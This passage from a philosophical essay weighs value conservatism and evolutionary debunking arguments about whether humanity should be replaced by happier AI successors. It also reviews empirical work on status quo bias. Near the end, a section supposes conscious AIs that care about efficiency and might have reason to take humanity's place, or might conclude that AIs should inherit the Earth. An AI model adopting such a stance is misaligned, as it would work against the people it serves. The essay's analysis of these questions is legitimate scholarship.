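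Even if humanity has a good of its own, lasting longer may not always promote that good. Finneron-Burns imagines a "Hell on Earth" in which everyone lives a wretched life, and it is hard to see how prolonging this would be good for humanity. Nebel's remarks about performances raise another doubt. It is bad for a performance to be stopped halfway, but not to end when the piece does. A successionist might say that humanity's piece ends when it has produced excellent successors. But a piece ends where it does because a composer chose that ending, and no one has chosen one for humanity. Without some reason to think that humanity has finished, pressing the button is more like stopping a performance partway through to make room for a better one.

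Johann Frick defends humanity without relying on what is good for it. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he compares two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The other is that sustaining humanity is the right response to its final value. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen groups Frick with Cohen as philosophers who treat humanity itself as something to conserve.

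Frick has to distinguish prolonging humanity from increasing its population. If the number of happy lives were all that mattered, many trillions of people living at once and then dying out would be no worse than the same number spread over a very long time. Frick answers that we can cherish and protect something without wanting more instances of it. So the reason to prolong humanity is not a reason to increase the population or to fill the Earth with twenty billion successors.

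Finneron-Burns objects that Frick's answer may prove too much. We can cherish the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes, but humans die. If we cherish the humans who exist and make no more, humanity ends. She suggests that humanity is more like a forest. To preserve a forest, people don't have to plant other forests, but they have to plant new trees in that one. This comparison seems to repair Frick's argument more than refute it. Finneron-Burns also asks how many trees make a forest, but we don't need an exact minimum to judge pressing a button that reduces the number of humans to zero.

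Frick thinks humanity is special because of its sense of history and its capacities for complex language, rational thought, morality, art, music and science. The successors could have all of these, so they could have final value of the same kind. Frick's reason not to press the button therefore depends on Cohen's idea that we should preserve the particular thing that has the value. For example, a fine plantation nearby is no reason to fell an old forest. If we accept that idea, Frick's version gives everyone a reason not to press the button, including people who don't feel attached to humanity.

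Frick says the aim is "not that humanity grimly soldiers on" but that it flourishes, so the reason to preserve humanity is not a reason to keep the species alive in any condition. He also imagines a future in which each generation starts over, knowing nothing of the one before. The species would survive, but much of what we mean by humanity would be gone.

Nebel's version fits a set of values less well than it fits humanity. It makes some sense to say that censorship is bad for a tradition of free inquiry, but a code of honour that requires duels might thrive and still not be worth caring about. Even when values are good, acting for their sake seems odd. Kind people care about others and rarely think about whether kindness is flourishing. In the button case, Nebel's version could give a reason to preserve a community that lives by good values, for the community's sake, but it is not a natural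 defence of the values themselves.

### Is it existence that matters, or history?

Cohen thought that a valuable thing has a claim on us because it exists. In *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022), David O'Brien restates this as a reason to favour things that exist independently, meaning they exist or will exist whatever anyone does. Quigley notes that this allows us to act now to protect something that doesn't exist yet but certainly will.

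O'Brien tests the idea with a case called Mirrored Histories, in which time has no beginning or end. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed, but at a certain moment it ceases to exist for ever. In the other, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. The thing exists for equally long in both, but only the first history includes its destruction. If you prefer the second history, and your own interests don't explain why, your preference supports Cohen.

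To rule out self-interest, O'Brien has the thing exist throughout the chooser's conscious life in both histories, either appearing just before they become conscious or disappearing just after they lose consciousness. Quigley grants that some preference for the second history may remain, but thinks it is too weak to explain much. Cohen believed that every sane person is conservative to some degree, yet we wouldn't question the sanity of someone who thought the two histories equally good. O'Brien's version therefore gives even a stranger to humanity a reason not to press the button, but if that reason is as weak as this preference, a modest improvement could outweigh it.

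In *Cohen-Conservatism revisited*, Richard Chappell (2008) reports another case against the importance of bare existence. Suppose God tells us that he has replaced some valuable things with better ones, in a region so far away that its light can never reach us. Few of us would feel any regret, which suggests that we want to keep a thing only if it has some connection to us.

But Chappell also imagines an Antarctic lake that has been under ice for millennia, whose strange organisms would become even more interesting if we exposed them to a virus that caused beneficial mutations. Exposing them seems repugnant, even though we have never had any connection to the lake. Chappell wonders whether our interference creates one, since it would seem less bad if God did the same before anyone discovered the lake. If so, part of the objection to the button is that people would be doing this to humanity,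 and that part would not apply if humanity died out from natural causes.

Sass thinks the most defensible form of value conservatism is about history. Historically significant things put us in touch with a cultural heritage, as Picasso's *Guernica* does and a reproduction does not. A consequentialist can reply that history simply makes these things more valuable. Sass therefore suggests that our reason to preserve a thing can be stronger than our reason to create it, and gives an example with numbers, which we can apply to a cathedral and a theme park:

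| | Strength of the reason to create it | Strength of the reason to preserve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cathedral | 90 | 98 |
| Theme park | 95 | 95 |

If a town has a reason of strength 95 to build a theme park and a reason of strength 90 to build a cathedral, it should build the park on an empty site. But if the cathedral already stands there, and the reason to keep it has strength 98, the town should keep it. If a thing's value matches the strength of our reason to create it, the town should keep the cathedral even though it is less valuable than the park.

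Sass suggests that the value added by age may not be the only reason to favor an old cathedral over a new one. In Sass's example, planning rules delay the theme park for so long that a newly built cathedral would have gained the same historical significance by the time the park opened. The town might still have more reason to keep its old cathedral than to build a new one because, Sass argues, destroying the old one would disrespect an existing heritage. Similarly, tearing down a war memorial to make room for rides insults the dead, but a town deciding what to build may insult nobody by choosing the rides and a smaller memorial.

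Our attitudes to regret differ in a similar way. We would worry about an executive who wept because the company had replaced an old office with a slightly better one, but we wouldn't reproach an art lover who wept because a painter had turned a good painting into a great one.

If humanity is like the cathedral, people could be right to create the successors on an empty Earth and also right not to replace humanity with them. The successors would not have the same protection at first, because they would arrive with no heritage of their own. But Sass is mainly concerned with buildings, memorials, constitutions and traditions, and respectful successors could look after many of these. Sass's version counts against pressing the button mostly because some traditions need people to carry them on. That reason has limits, since Sass would usually let a town clear a historic building to make room for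 a vital hospital.

### Is value conservatism only affection?

*Against Conservatism About Value*, a later reply, quotes Chappell calling Cohen's argument "without question, the best objection to utilitarianism" he had encountered. But in 2008 Chappell also worried that Cohen was turning personal affection into a principle. We are all partial to the people we love, and wouldn't wish for a world in which we had better relationships with completely different people. Chappell suspected that love distorts our preferences here, which is fortunate but perhaps not strictly rational. Cohen extends the same partiality to things that nobody loves. On his view, once a teenage mother's child exists, even strangers have reason to be glad of it, though they had no such reason beforehand.

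The worry is serious because many of the most persuasive examples involve a child, a spouse or a friend. Chappell defends Cohen with the example of someone choosing between a Tintoretto and a slightly better Picasso. It is easy to pass up the Tintoretto before you own it, but hard to give it up afterwards. This may show that we have special reason to keep existing things, but an owner has also had time to grow fond of the painting. According to a remark Chappell reports from a discussion with Cohen, you can replace one rosebush with an equally beautiful one and lose nothing much, but replacing the whole garden seems a real loss. Attachment could explain this too, since people tend to love gardens more than single bushes.

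If Chappell's worry is right, people who love humanity will not want to press the button, and their love may be good. But someone without that love would not be overlooking a reason that Cohen identified.

Quigley accepts that conservatism grows out of attachment and tries to justify it on that basis. We invest time and attention in the things around us, and it hurts when someone severs our attachment to them. That pain is a harm whether the thing is a college or Cohen's eraser, and even if the thing is bad. People who love a suburban way of life are still harmed if justice and the climate require them to change it. A moderate conservative might treat a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it is, but treating it as three times as valuable would be going too far. Quigley sees no final conflict between conservatism and maximising value, because a maximiser can count both the pain of broken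 attachments and the value of being someone who forms them.

In the button case, humanity's grief therefore becomes a loss to weigh against the successors' gains. In the earlier illustration, replacing 10 billion humans with as many slightly happier AIs gained 10 billion units of well-being per century. Suppose grief at the end of humanity lowers the well-being of each of the last 10 billion people by 5 units. The total loss is 50 billion units, which the successors' gains offset after five centuries. After that, the net gain keeps growing, with no further loss because nobody is left to grieve.

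Whoever makes the decision is alive and probably attached to humanity, so a reason based on attachment need not lapse before anyone can act on it. Toby Handfield argues that the most important reasons to prolong our species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. Handfield expects impartial reasons to favour extinction eventually, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between those reasons and their attachments. Reasons based on attachment can last a long time, since each new generation forms its own attachments.

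But people could also deliberately let these attachments fade. The button takes more than one generation to work, so parents could raise each smaller generation to expect less of the human future, until the last children hardly minded that it was ending. Most parents who love humanity would regard this upbringing as part of the loss, though it would be an improvement if pain were the only objection to pressing the button.

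Quigley could reply that the ability to form attachments is itself valuable, so it would be bad to raise children without it. But the last children might love their friends, their gardens and the AIs around them, and lack only an attachment to humanity. If their parents are right to mind that, it must be because humanity is worth being attached to.

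## Whether the reasons survive an evolutionary explanation of our values

Most people think humanity is worth being attached to, but natural selection would probably have led them to think so even if humanity were not. A debunker can use this explanation to argue against the belief that human life is worth preserving, which Cohen and Scheffler both rely on. But the same kind of explanation may count against the successionist's belief that happier lives are worth creating.

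### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street (2006) directs the argument against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone's attitudes to them are, or would be after reflection. For example, a realist would say that torture would still be wrong even if everyone approved of it and still approved after careful thought.

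Street starts from judgements that people make in almost every culture, such as that we have a reason to do what keeps us alive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should return favours. People could have believed the opposite, for instance that someone's kindness is a reason to hurt them. Hardly anyone does, and creatures that did would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help others who have groomed or shared food with them.

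Street thinks natural selection acted on simple tendencies, like the pull a bird feels to feed its chicks, rather than on finished moral beliefs, and that these tendencies later influenced what people judged once they could reason in language. Culture and reflection have changed our judgements a great deal since. But if we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs fathered by other males and whose females soon afterwards mate with the killers, our considered views about infanticide would presumably be very different. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and claims only that the outline is likely.

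The argument then runs as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings judge to be valuable.
2. If realism is true, this influence either has no relation to the independent truths about value or has some relation to them.
3. If it has no relation to them (the first horn), most of our value judgements are probably mistaken, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
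4. If it has some relation to them (the second horn), selection must have favoured ancestors who could detect truths about value. This is a scientific hypothesis, and there is a better one.
5. Realists must therefore accept either widespread scepticism or bad science, so we should reject realism.

Street explains the first horn by comparing us to people who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. They might arrive, but only by luck. A realist could answer that people can reflect on their values, just as sailors can correct their course with a compass. But a compass doesn't depend on the wind, whereas we can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, and selection influenced those too. Someone who wonders whether humans really matter might appeal to fairness, for example, but our sense of fairness also has an evolutionary history.

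On the second horn, the realist has to explain why detecting truths about value would have helped our ancestors. Noticing a fire or a predator helps because either may kill you, but a truth about value poses no such danger. Street's simpler alternative is that parents who judged that they should look after their children did so, and more of those children survived. This would have happened whether or not the judgement was true, because the judgement helped by prompting the behaviour, much as a reflex pulls your hand away from a hot surface.

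This explanation also covers judgements that many of us now reject, such as that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of our own group. If selection had favoured moral judgements because they were true, it would be hard to explain why we tend to make this one. That is uncomfortable for anyone defending humanity against AI successors, because a preference for humans looks a good deal like a preference for one's own group.

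Street still thinks that some things, such as broken bones, really are bad. They are bad because creatures like us take them to be bad and this judgement holds up when we examine it in light of everything else we value. On this antirealist view, there is no independent truth about value for evolution to have missed. Successionists who cite Street to show that love of humanity is a mistake would therefore be contradicting Street's conclusion.

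Not all realists have conceded. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that one horn of the dilemma is tenable for the realist whether we suppose a normative claim is true or false. If it is true that human life is valuable, for example, selection has given us a true belief without favoring it for its truth, and a realist could accept this as good fortune. That may reassure someone already confident that human life is valuable, but it is less help to someone undecided about the button, who wants to know whether the claim is true and so can't start by assuming it.

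### What a debunker has to assume

Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) treats evolutionary debunking as one case of a familiar kind of argument. A doting mother believes that whatever her son does is admirable, and she would believe the same if he did the opposite. Once she notices this, she should stop relying on her belief. A debunking argument removes support for a belief without showing that it is false, so her son may still be admirable.

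Such arguments are easy to misuse. Some people have speculated that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because a painful skin disease made him loathe himself. Even if this is true, it doesn't refute what he wrote, since he gave reasons that we can examine. A belief's origins matter most when we have only an intuition to support it. Cohen's case for keeping existing things rests partly on intuition, because many people will accept it only if they share his reaction to the statue.

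Kahane thinks debunkers often overlook their own assumption that our value judgements aim at an objective truth. The kitchen scale that always reads two kilos is faulty only because the flour on it has a weight that doesn't depend on the reading. If our deepest concerns are the source of value, there is no independent truth for them to match, so it makes little sense to complain that evolution didn't shape them to be accurate. Oddly, this means people could lose a reason to leave the button alone merely by changing their minds about the nature of value.

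Debunking is also hard to confine to the values the debunker wants to reject. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene suggests that faraway children in need fail to move us because our ancestors never dealt with distant people, and he doubts that this excuses us from helping. But evolution also explains why we think we should help anybody. Kahane imagines a man who devotes his life to counting the blades of grass in his own garden. You could tell him that his garden is nothing special and that he should count all the grass in the world, but if counting grass is pointless, this is no improvement. Similarly, if evolution discredits our concern for the people near us, it is difficult to see how extending that concern to all sentient beings could justify it.

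Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, makes this point against Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who use evolution to undermine partiality but not the principle of universal benevolence. Kahane argues that if their argument succeeds, we must also give up our conviction that suffering is bad, and that if we can defend this conviction, their argument against partiality fails. The conviction has an especially obvious evolutionary explanation, since creatures that disliked pain were more likely to avoid injury and survive. Kahane was not writing about AI, but the dilemma seems to apply to Shiller, whose case depends on the claim that greater well-being is worth bringing about.

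A successionist might answer that pain is special because anyone who feels it can tell directly that it is bad. Street describes a patient who takes a drug and still has the same sensation but no longer minds it, or even enjoys it. The sensation no longer seems to give this patient a reason to make it stop. If it doesn't, the badness of pain depends at least partly on our attitude to it. Successionists who accept this can still object to pain, but they have allowed that attitudes, which include people's love of humanity, help to determine what is good and bad.

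The debunker's best remaining option is to challenge some of our values more than others. Kahane doubts that evolution straightforwardly explains all our value judgements, because they vary so much between and within cultures. If it explains some better than others, we should lower our confidence most in those it explains best. Partiality towards one's own kind has a plainer evolutionary explanation than concern for strangers on another continent, so perhaps we should trust it less. This is reasonable, but it doesn't justify ignoring partiality altogether. Kahane also doubts that removing everything evolution had influenced would leave us with utilitarianism.

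### Where debunking strikes the conservative argument

We can state the argument for keeping humanity in two premises:

1. Human lives and practices are valuable.
2. Existing valuable things give us reasons to preserve them.

It follows that we have a reason to preserve human lives and practices. Street's and Kahane's papers on debunking do not discuss this argument, so applying them to Cohen and Scheffler is an inference. The closest direct link is Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu's suspicion that Cohen's conservatism is an instance of status quo bias. Nebel (2015) shares this suspicion in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*. Status quo bias is a psychological explanation, though, not an evolutionary one. Scheffler mentions evolution, but only to say that it wouldn't make our wish for others to outlive us any less genuine.

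A debunker could object to the first premise that natural selection would have made us value human life whether or not it was valuable. A successionist can't easily use this objection, because they think the AIs' lives would be better than ours by standards on which our lives are also good. If happiness, friendship and knowledge are valuable in the successors, they are valuable in us too. The successionist can more easily challenge the idea that humanity has a value beyond that of the individual lives in it. People tend to think highly of groups they belong to, and we would expect this even if the groups had no value beyond that of their members' lives.

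The second premise is more vulnerable. A forager who has a reliable waterhole and hears of a slightly better one would miss a small improvement by staying, but could die of thirst by leaving. Creatures in this position might well evolve to cling to what they had, and their descendants might come to feel that existing things have a special claim on them. This story is a guess, but Kahane thinks a debunker needs only to show that some story of this kind is likely, not which one is true. It wouldn't help the conservative if the tendency had spread through random genetic change instead, because a random process is no better at tracking the truth.

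How much this matters depends on which defence of humanity we have in mind.

| Account | What it needs | What a debunker can attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen | Humanity is valuable, and existing valuable things deserve to be kept | Both claims |
| Scheffler | People are attached to humanity, and humanity is worth valuing | The claim that it is worth valuing |
| Frankfurt | People love humanity | Nothing, unless they add that humanity deserves their love |

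Cohen wanted us to value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, so the thing has to be valuable. He also wanted the reason to apply to people who feel no attachment to it. Richard Chappell (2008) thinks the whole dispute depends on whether everything with intrinsic value deserves to be cherished, or only the things we love. If only the things we love do, the second premise becomes much narrower and easier to defend against a debunker, but Cohen's reason no longer applies to people who feel no attachment. Nebel's version is about as vulnerable to debunking as Cohen's, since it requires humanity to be worth caring about for its own sake and to have a good of its own.

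For Scheffler, valuing something involves emotions and the belief that the thing is valuable. An evolutionary explanation of our values might undermine the belief but leave the emotions, as when people who have lost their faith are still moved by childhood hymns. Scheffler could drop the requirement that a thing be worth valuing for us to have a reason to preserve it, but he would then have to say that a man devoted to his great-grandfather's feud has a reason to pass it on.

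In Harry Frankfurt's view, children are so important to their parents because their parents love them, and this love doesn't come from noticing that the children are especially valuable. If love isn't a judgment about the child, explaining where it came from can't show that it is mistaken. Extended to humanity, this view would give people who love humanity a reason to keep it without having to prove that it deserves to be kept, but it would give no reason to anyone else.

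### A parent who learns where parental love comes from

Suppose Ana, who has a six-year-old son, learns from a book on evolutionary biology that tendencies to care for one's children spread because the children inherited them. She realises that she would probably have loved any child of hers about as much as she loves him. It is not obvious what, if anything, she should change.

Some of her beliefs may need revising. If she thinks her son is the most gifted child in his class, she now has an explanation for that belief that doesn't depend on his being gifted, and she should judge his schoolwork more impartially. But her love doesn't consist in thinking he is gifted, or in any other belief that might turn out to be false, so the biology gives her no reason to revise it. When he has a fever in the night, she gets up because he is ill and he is her son, and both are as true as they were before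 she read the book.

Other discoveries could properly affect how she feels. If she had fallen in love with a man because she thought he had pulled her out of a river, and then learned that somebody else had done it, she might reasonably feel differently about him, because she had relied on a false belief. She learns of no such error from the biology book. The strongest reply to the debunker is that an attachment is not a belief, so you can explain it completely without showing that it is mistaken.

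However, it has a limit, which Kahane's discussion of Derek Parfit shows. Parfit thought that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude is neutral about whether the attitude is justified, except that we can no longer argue that it must be justified because everyone has it. Kahane replies that the explanation can also undermine our *belief* that the attitude is justified, especially when this belief rests only on intuition.

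Suppose Ana has saved £3,000 for her son's music lessons, and a charity could use the money to save a stranger's child. If she thinks she is entitled to spend it on her son, that judgement could be wrong, and evolution explains why it would seem obvious to her. Debunking therefore doesn't undermine her love for her son, but it may weaken her confidence that she is right to act on it. People deciding about the button are in an easier position than Ana, because no AI exists yet that would go without what they keep. But as well as feeling attached, they too need to think that their attachment gives them a reason.

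An evolutionary explanation of Ana's love for her son gives her no reason to love him less, though its implications depend on what value is. If value is objective, the explanation casts doubt on her belief that she may favour her son, but it also casts doubt on her belief that a stranger's suffering matters, so she has no firm basis for condemning herself. If value depends on our attitudes, her reasons depend on what she would care about after careful reflection, and she would almost certainly still care about her son.

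The evolutionary story likewise gives people who love humanity no reason to press the button. But this doesn't show that they have a reason *not* to press it. If value is objective and the debunking argument succeeds completely, nobody is justified in believing that there is a reason to do anything, including to act on a love of humanity.

### Do bad origins spoil present reasons?

Nebel uses the rules of the road to test a version of the tempting idea that if something began for no good reason, there can be no good reason to keep it. A minority of countries drive on the left, and we can suppose that their first legislators chose that side arbitrarily. In his example, a genie offers the British Parliament a switch to the right at no cost, reversing every road sign and giving drivers vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left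 just because it is the current side.

Parliament has no reason to refuse the genie because nothing about driving on the left is worth preserving for its own sake. This would be true even if the original choice had not been arbitrary. Suppose the legislators were motivated by a superstition among left-handed people that nobody holds any more. Their motive wouldn't make driving on the left any more worth keeping today. Nebel adds that it is a fallacy to conclude that there is no reason for a practice now just because nobody had one at the start.

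A defender of humanity can say that friendship, music and family life do have qualities worth preserving. If they do, it doesn't matter that they came from a process with no purpose, so an accidental origin is not enough by itself to make human life replaceable.

It doesn't answer Kahane, whose question is how we *know* that these things are worth preserving. Drivers have to obey a law about which side to drive on even if legislators chose the side by tossing a coin, but a belief that there is life on Mars is unjustified if you formed it that way. As with the traffic law, the origins of the human way of life don't settle whether we should continue it. But our belief that it deserves to continue is more like the belief about Mars, unless we have a better reason to hold it.

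### Cohen on beliefs we owe to our upbringing

Cohen worried about a similar problem in his own life. He grew up in a communist home in Montreal and remained a firm egalitarian. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a lecture published in 2000, he imagines identical twins raised from birth by different families. One becomes a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. When they meet, each has heard the other's arguments and learned how to answer them. But each realises that she would hold her sister's religion if they had been swapped as babies. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for both to keep their beliefs. He admits that he would be disturbed to discover he had a twin who grew up in a middle-of-the-road home and was comfortable with limited inequality.

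He sets out the problem as an argument:

1. It is not rational to believe one thing rather than a rival if you know that you lack good reason to.
2. You lack good reason to if you can't justifiably think that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival belief.
3. Many people can see that they hold a belief because of their upbringing, and not because their grounds are better than those of people who disagree.
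4. Such beliefs are therefore irrational.

People who believe that the Earth is round can escape this problem, because they can show that their grounds are better than those of people whose parents taught them that it is flat. But the problem also arises outside religion and politics. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work because moving from Montreal to Europe was more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. At Oxford he came to believe that some statements are true purely because of what their words mean. Most people of his generation who studied philosophy at Harvard, where W. V. O. Quine taught, rejected this. Cohen worked hard on Quine's arguments and decided that they were bad, but he could not believe it was an accident that Oxford students tended to accept the idea and Harvard students tended to reject it.

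Cohen does not apply this argument to his conservatism, but we can. Suppose he had a twin who became a fellow of a college that reinvents itself every ten years, and who thinks nothing of value is lost when it does. Each would find his own view natural. Evolution can shape a species' values much as upbringing shapes a person's. Darwin remarked that if humans had evolved to be more like bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A reflective species of this kind might also think it obvious that each generation should make way for a better one. It is hard to see how Cohen could prove to them that his grounds were better than theirs in the way he could prove that the Earth is round.

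In a reply also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, the philosopher Martijn Boot argues that Cohen confuses what first caused a belief with what sustains it now. Cohen may have picked up his view of meaning at Oxford, but he kept it because he had studied the opposing arguments and found them weak. Reflection sometimes changes people's minds, as when David Hume gave up the Presbyterian faith he had inherited. Boot adds that we can rationally think our reasons are better than our opponents' without being able to prove it, as Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein both did in their dispute about physics.

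This is a fair defence of conservatives who have worked through Shiller's argument and still find Cohen's more convincing, since they are not merely repeating what they inherited. But Boot accepts that upbringing also influences how we reflect, and concludes that it is irrational to hold such beliefs without any doubt. Evolution's influence on our reflection is harder to escape than a university's, because Cohen could have spent a year at Harvard, but no one can live as a member of a species that evolved differently. So it seems right to hold the second premise with some doubt. The same doubt should apply to the successionist's belief that only the amount of well-being counts.

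Early in the lecture, Cohen observes that we find it easier to accept that our past has shaped our feelings than that it has shaped our beliefs, because doubts about whether our beliefs are rational are more unsettling. That fits the case of Ana. It also suggests that the safest parts of Cohen's conservatism are those that rest on feeling. He could learn exactly why he loved All Souls and go on loving it without misgivings, but he would have more reason to hesitate over his claim that a stranger who had never loved the college ought to regret its loss.

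### The reply protects bad attachments too

The forum writer who kept a preference for humans despite tracing it to biology relies heavily on the difference between attachments and beliefs. The writer agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans, and does not expect other people to prefer the writer's family to their own. The writer hopes people can agree that everyone should be free to prefer their own family, and that most people want the species to continue.

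One critic answered that biology also gave us a preference for defeating and hurting opponents, and that it took hard work to keep it under control. If we may keep an attachment simply because it is hardwired, we may keep our cruelty too. Another reader thought the comparison misleading, because aggression now gets in the way of other things we want, while some inherited preferences do not. The critic replied that a preference for humans also gets in the way of other things we want, because if we fill the world with humans and leave no room for sentient AIs, we may end up with less joy and variety.

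The critic is right that an attachment's biological origin doesn't justify it. So if the only defense of love of humanity is that it isn't a belief and therefore can't be mistaken, the same defense applies to a family feud or contempt for foreigners. Quigley would accept part of this conclusion, since he thinks attachments can give us reasons to keep even things of fairly neutral value. But most people will want a way to tell good attachments from bad ones.

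Street gives the example of an antirealist view, which doesn't rely on objective values. On this view, you have a reason if you would still judge that you have it after testing all your value judgements against one another. A man might think foreigners deserve worse treatment than his neighbours, but also believe that people shouldn't suffer for things they can't help, and realise that nobody chooses where to be born. His view of foreigners would then be mistaken by his own standards, however natural it feels to him.

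Love of humanity would probably do better than cruelty in this test. People can want humanity to continue without wishing harm to anyone, and that wish fits well with much else they care about, such as their families, their languages and the work they hope others will carry on. But it also has to fit with their concern for fairness, and some people will decide after reflection that it is too much like racism. If someone reflects as carefully as anybody could and has no attachment to humanity left, then by this test they make no mistake in pressing the button.

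Cohen wanted to offer a reason to exactly this person. If he was right that everybody is conservative to some degree, then on Street's view nearly all human beings have some reason to leave the button alone, though only because of what they already care about. That would be part of what Cohen wanted. His main evidence for this psychological claim was the horror he expected people to feel at the man who replaces his flesh with artificial parts.

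### An AI would have its own standpoint

If reasons depend on the attitudes of whoever has them, conscious AIs could have reasons of their own. Street imagines two communities whose attitudes lead them to use the word "good" for different things. If value depends on attitudes, the communities mean different things by the word, so neither is mistaken and no further standard could show which is right. If AIs cared about knowledge and efficiency and saw no point in keeping old things, they might have a good reason to take humanity's place, and we would have a good reason to stop them.

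This doesn't weaken the case for leaving the button alone, because human beings make that decision and the AIs have no standpoint until people create them. Ana doesn't have to convince strangers that her son matters more than their children before she gets up to look after him. But it does mean we can't count on AIs that already exist to see that humanity ought to be preserved, however intelligent they are. Likewise, the visitors from another planet whom Cohen's argument seemed to cover would have reason to regret our absence only if something in their own outlook made them care about it.

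An AI wouldn't be a neutral judge of the dispute either. Street points out that we could construct a similar dilemma for causes other than evolution that have had a large enough influence on someone's values, and an AI's training is such a cause. Suppose an AI said, after long reflection, that AIs should inherit the Earth. If its training data and the behaviour its developers rewarded were enough to explain why it said so, whether or not it was true, people who distrusted their own love of humanity because of its origins would have no better reason to trust the AI's verdict.

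## Whether the wish to preserve is only status quo bias

Skeptics can explain the intuition that existing things deserve to be kept as status quo bias, which is a simpler explanation than evolution. Psychologists can make almost any option more popular by telling people that they already have it. Street's dilemma threatens value judgements in general, including the successionist's, but this explanation threatens only the conservative intuition. A successionist can accept that the intuition is a bias and still think that happiness, friendship and human lives are good.

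Nebel defines status quo bias as a tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the current one, and leaves open whether the tendency is irrational. But Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, count only irrational preferences as status quo bias. On their definition, evidence that people tend to keep what they have doesn't show that they are biased without further evidence that they are making a mistake.

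### What the experiments found

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one, the students had inherited money from a great-uncle and could invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students read that they had inherited cash. Others read that much of the money was already in one of the four investments and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Of the students who started with cash, 32% chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% of those who already held the bonds and 21% of those who held a different investment.

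Most of the other options followed the same pattern. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results in a rough formula:

share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × share choosing it when nothing is.

If two options would otherwise split people evenly, making one the status quo gives it a lead of about 59% to 41%. In another question, students imagined running a consulting firm that could move between an older office and a newer, more convenient one, with all moving costs paid. On a comparable scale, those in the older office would give up about 10% of the rent to have the newer one, but those in the newer office wanted about 22% off to leave it.

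These students had no money at stake, but people also favour what they have in real life. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred their own combination, and fewer than 6% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among the customers with unreliable service, 58% preferred to keep it, and fewer than 6% wanted the first group's combination. Professional training doesn't seem to remove such effects. *Gains Losses and Judges* (2025) reports eight studies in which more than a thousand sitting judges showed status quo bias and related biases when evaluating legal cases.

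A related bias is the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once we own it. Experimenters gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, then let them swap. About half the students should have wanted the other gift, but roughly 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord admit that this may not be an error, because the students may have become fond of their mugs. They add that fondness is not enough in ethics, where we must judge which outcome is better, not just report what we like. Scheffler would reply that an attachment can itself be a reason, though few people would say so about a mug they had just been given.

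A large replication suggests that the bias depends on the kind of choice. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, put four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions to two groups of just over 300 Americans online. They found the bias in decisions about a safety budget, an inheritance and a college job, but little or none in the choice of a car's colour. They suggest that changing the colour of a car on order costs almost nothing and involves no uncertainty, whereas people may have imagined the trouble of moving to a new college even though the question didn't mention it. If so, some of what looks like bias is ordinary caution. Caution can't be the whole explanation, since the inheritance question ruled out any significant cost and people still favoured what they had.

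The psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall studied something closer to Cohen's subject. They found that people tend to assume that existing things are good (existence bias) and that things that have lasted longer are better (longevity bias). *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports that both biases vary with how much a person resists change. This makes Cohen's claim that everybody is conservative to some degree harder to defend, although people who resist change less may still resist it a little.

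*Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo* (Blanchar and Eidelman, 2024) combined seven datasets from 535 people and found that people demand stronger evidence for changing things than for leaving them alone. The difference was about 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is fairly large. People also looked harder for information about the alternatives than about the current arrangement. An undecided person reading Shiller might therefore look closely at the case for pressing the button and barely examine the case for leaving it alone.

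### The reversal tests

Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to tell when a preference for the present state of things is a mistake. They applied it to people who oppose using genetic engineering to make everyone more intelligent, even if it were medically safe. The reversal test works as follows:

1. Take a proposal to change some quantity, such as average intelligence, that critics expect to do more harm than good.
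2. Ask the critics whether a change in the opposite direction would also do more harm than good.
3. If they say yes, they are committed to thinking that the present level is better than the levels just above and just below it.
4. Ask them to explain why. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

The suspicion of status quo bias is reasonable because a quantity like intelligence could take many values, and very few of them can be better than the values just above and below. It would be a coincidence if the current value were one of those few. People who oppose changing a quantity can sometimes explain the coincidence. Making everybody four inches taller or shorter would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit. If human hearts worked better at a slightly different size relative to the body, natural selection would probably have produced that size.

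People who oppose a change often say that making it would cost too much or be too risky. Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test to address this objection. Suppose average intelligence is 100, and a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water and will lower it by 10 points. Doctors have a gene therapy that permanently adds 10 points. Most people would use it, which keeps the average at 100. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and unless somebody intervenes, the average will rise to 110. It would be absurd to put more poison in the water to prevent this. But the therapy would have produced the same average of 110 if there had never been any poison. If we would accept reaching 110 this way, Bostrom and Ord think we have a strong reason to use the therapy even without the poison.

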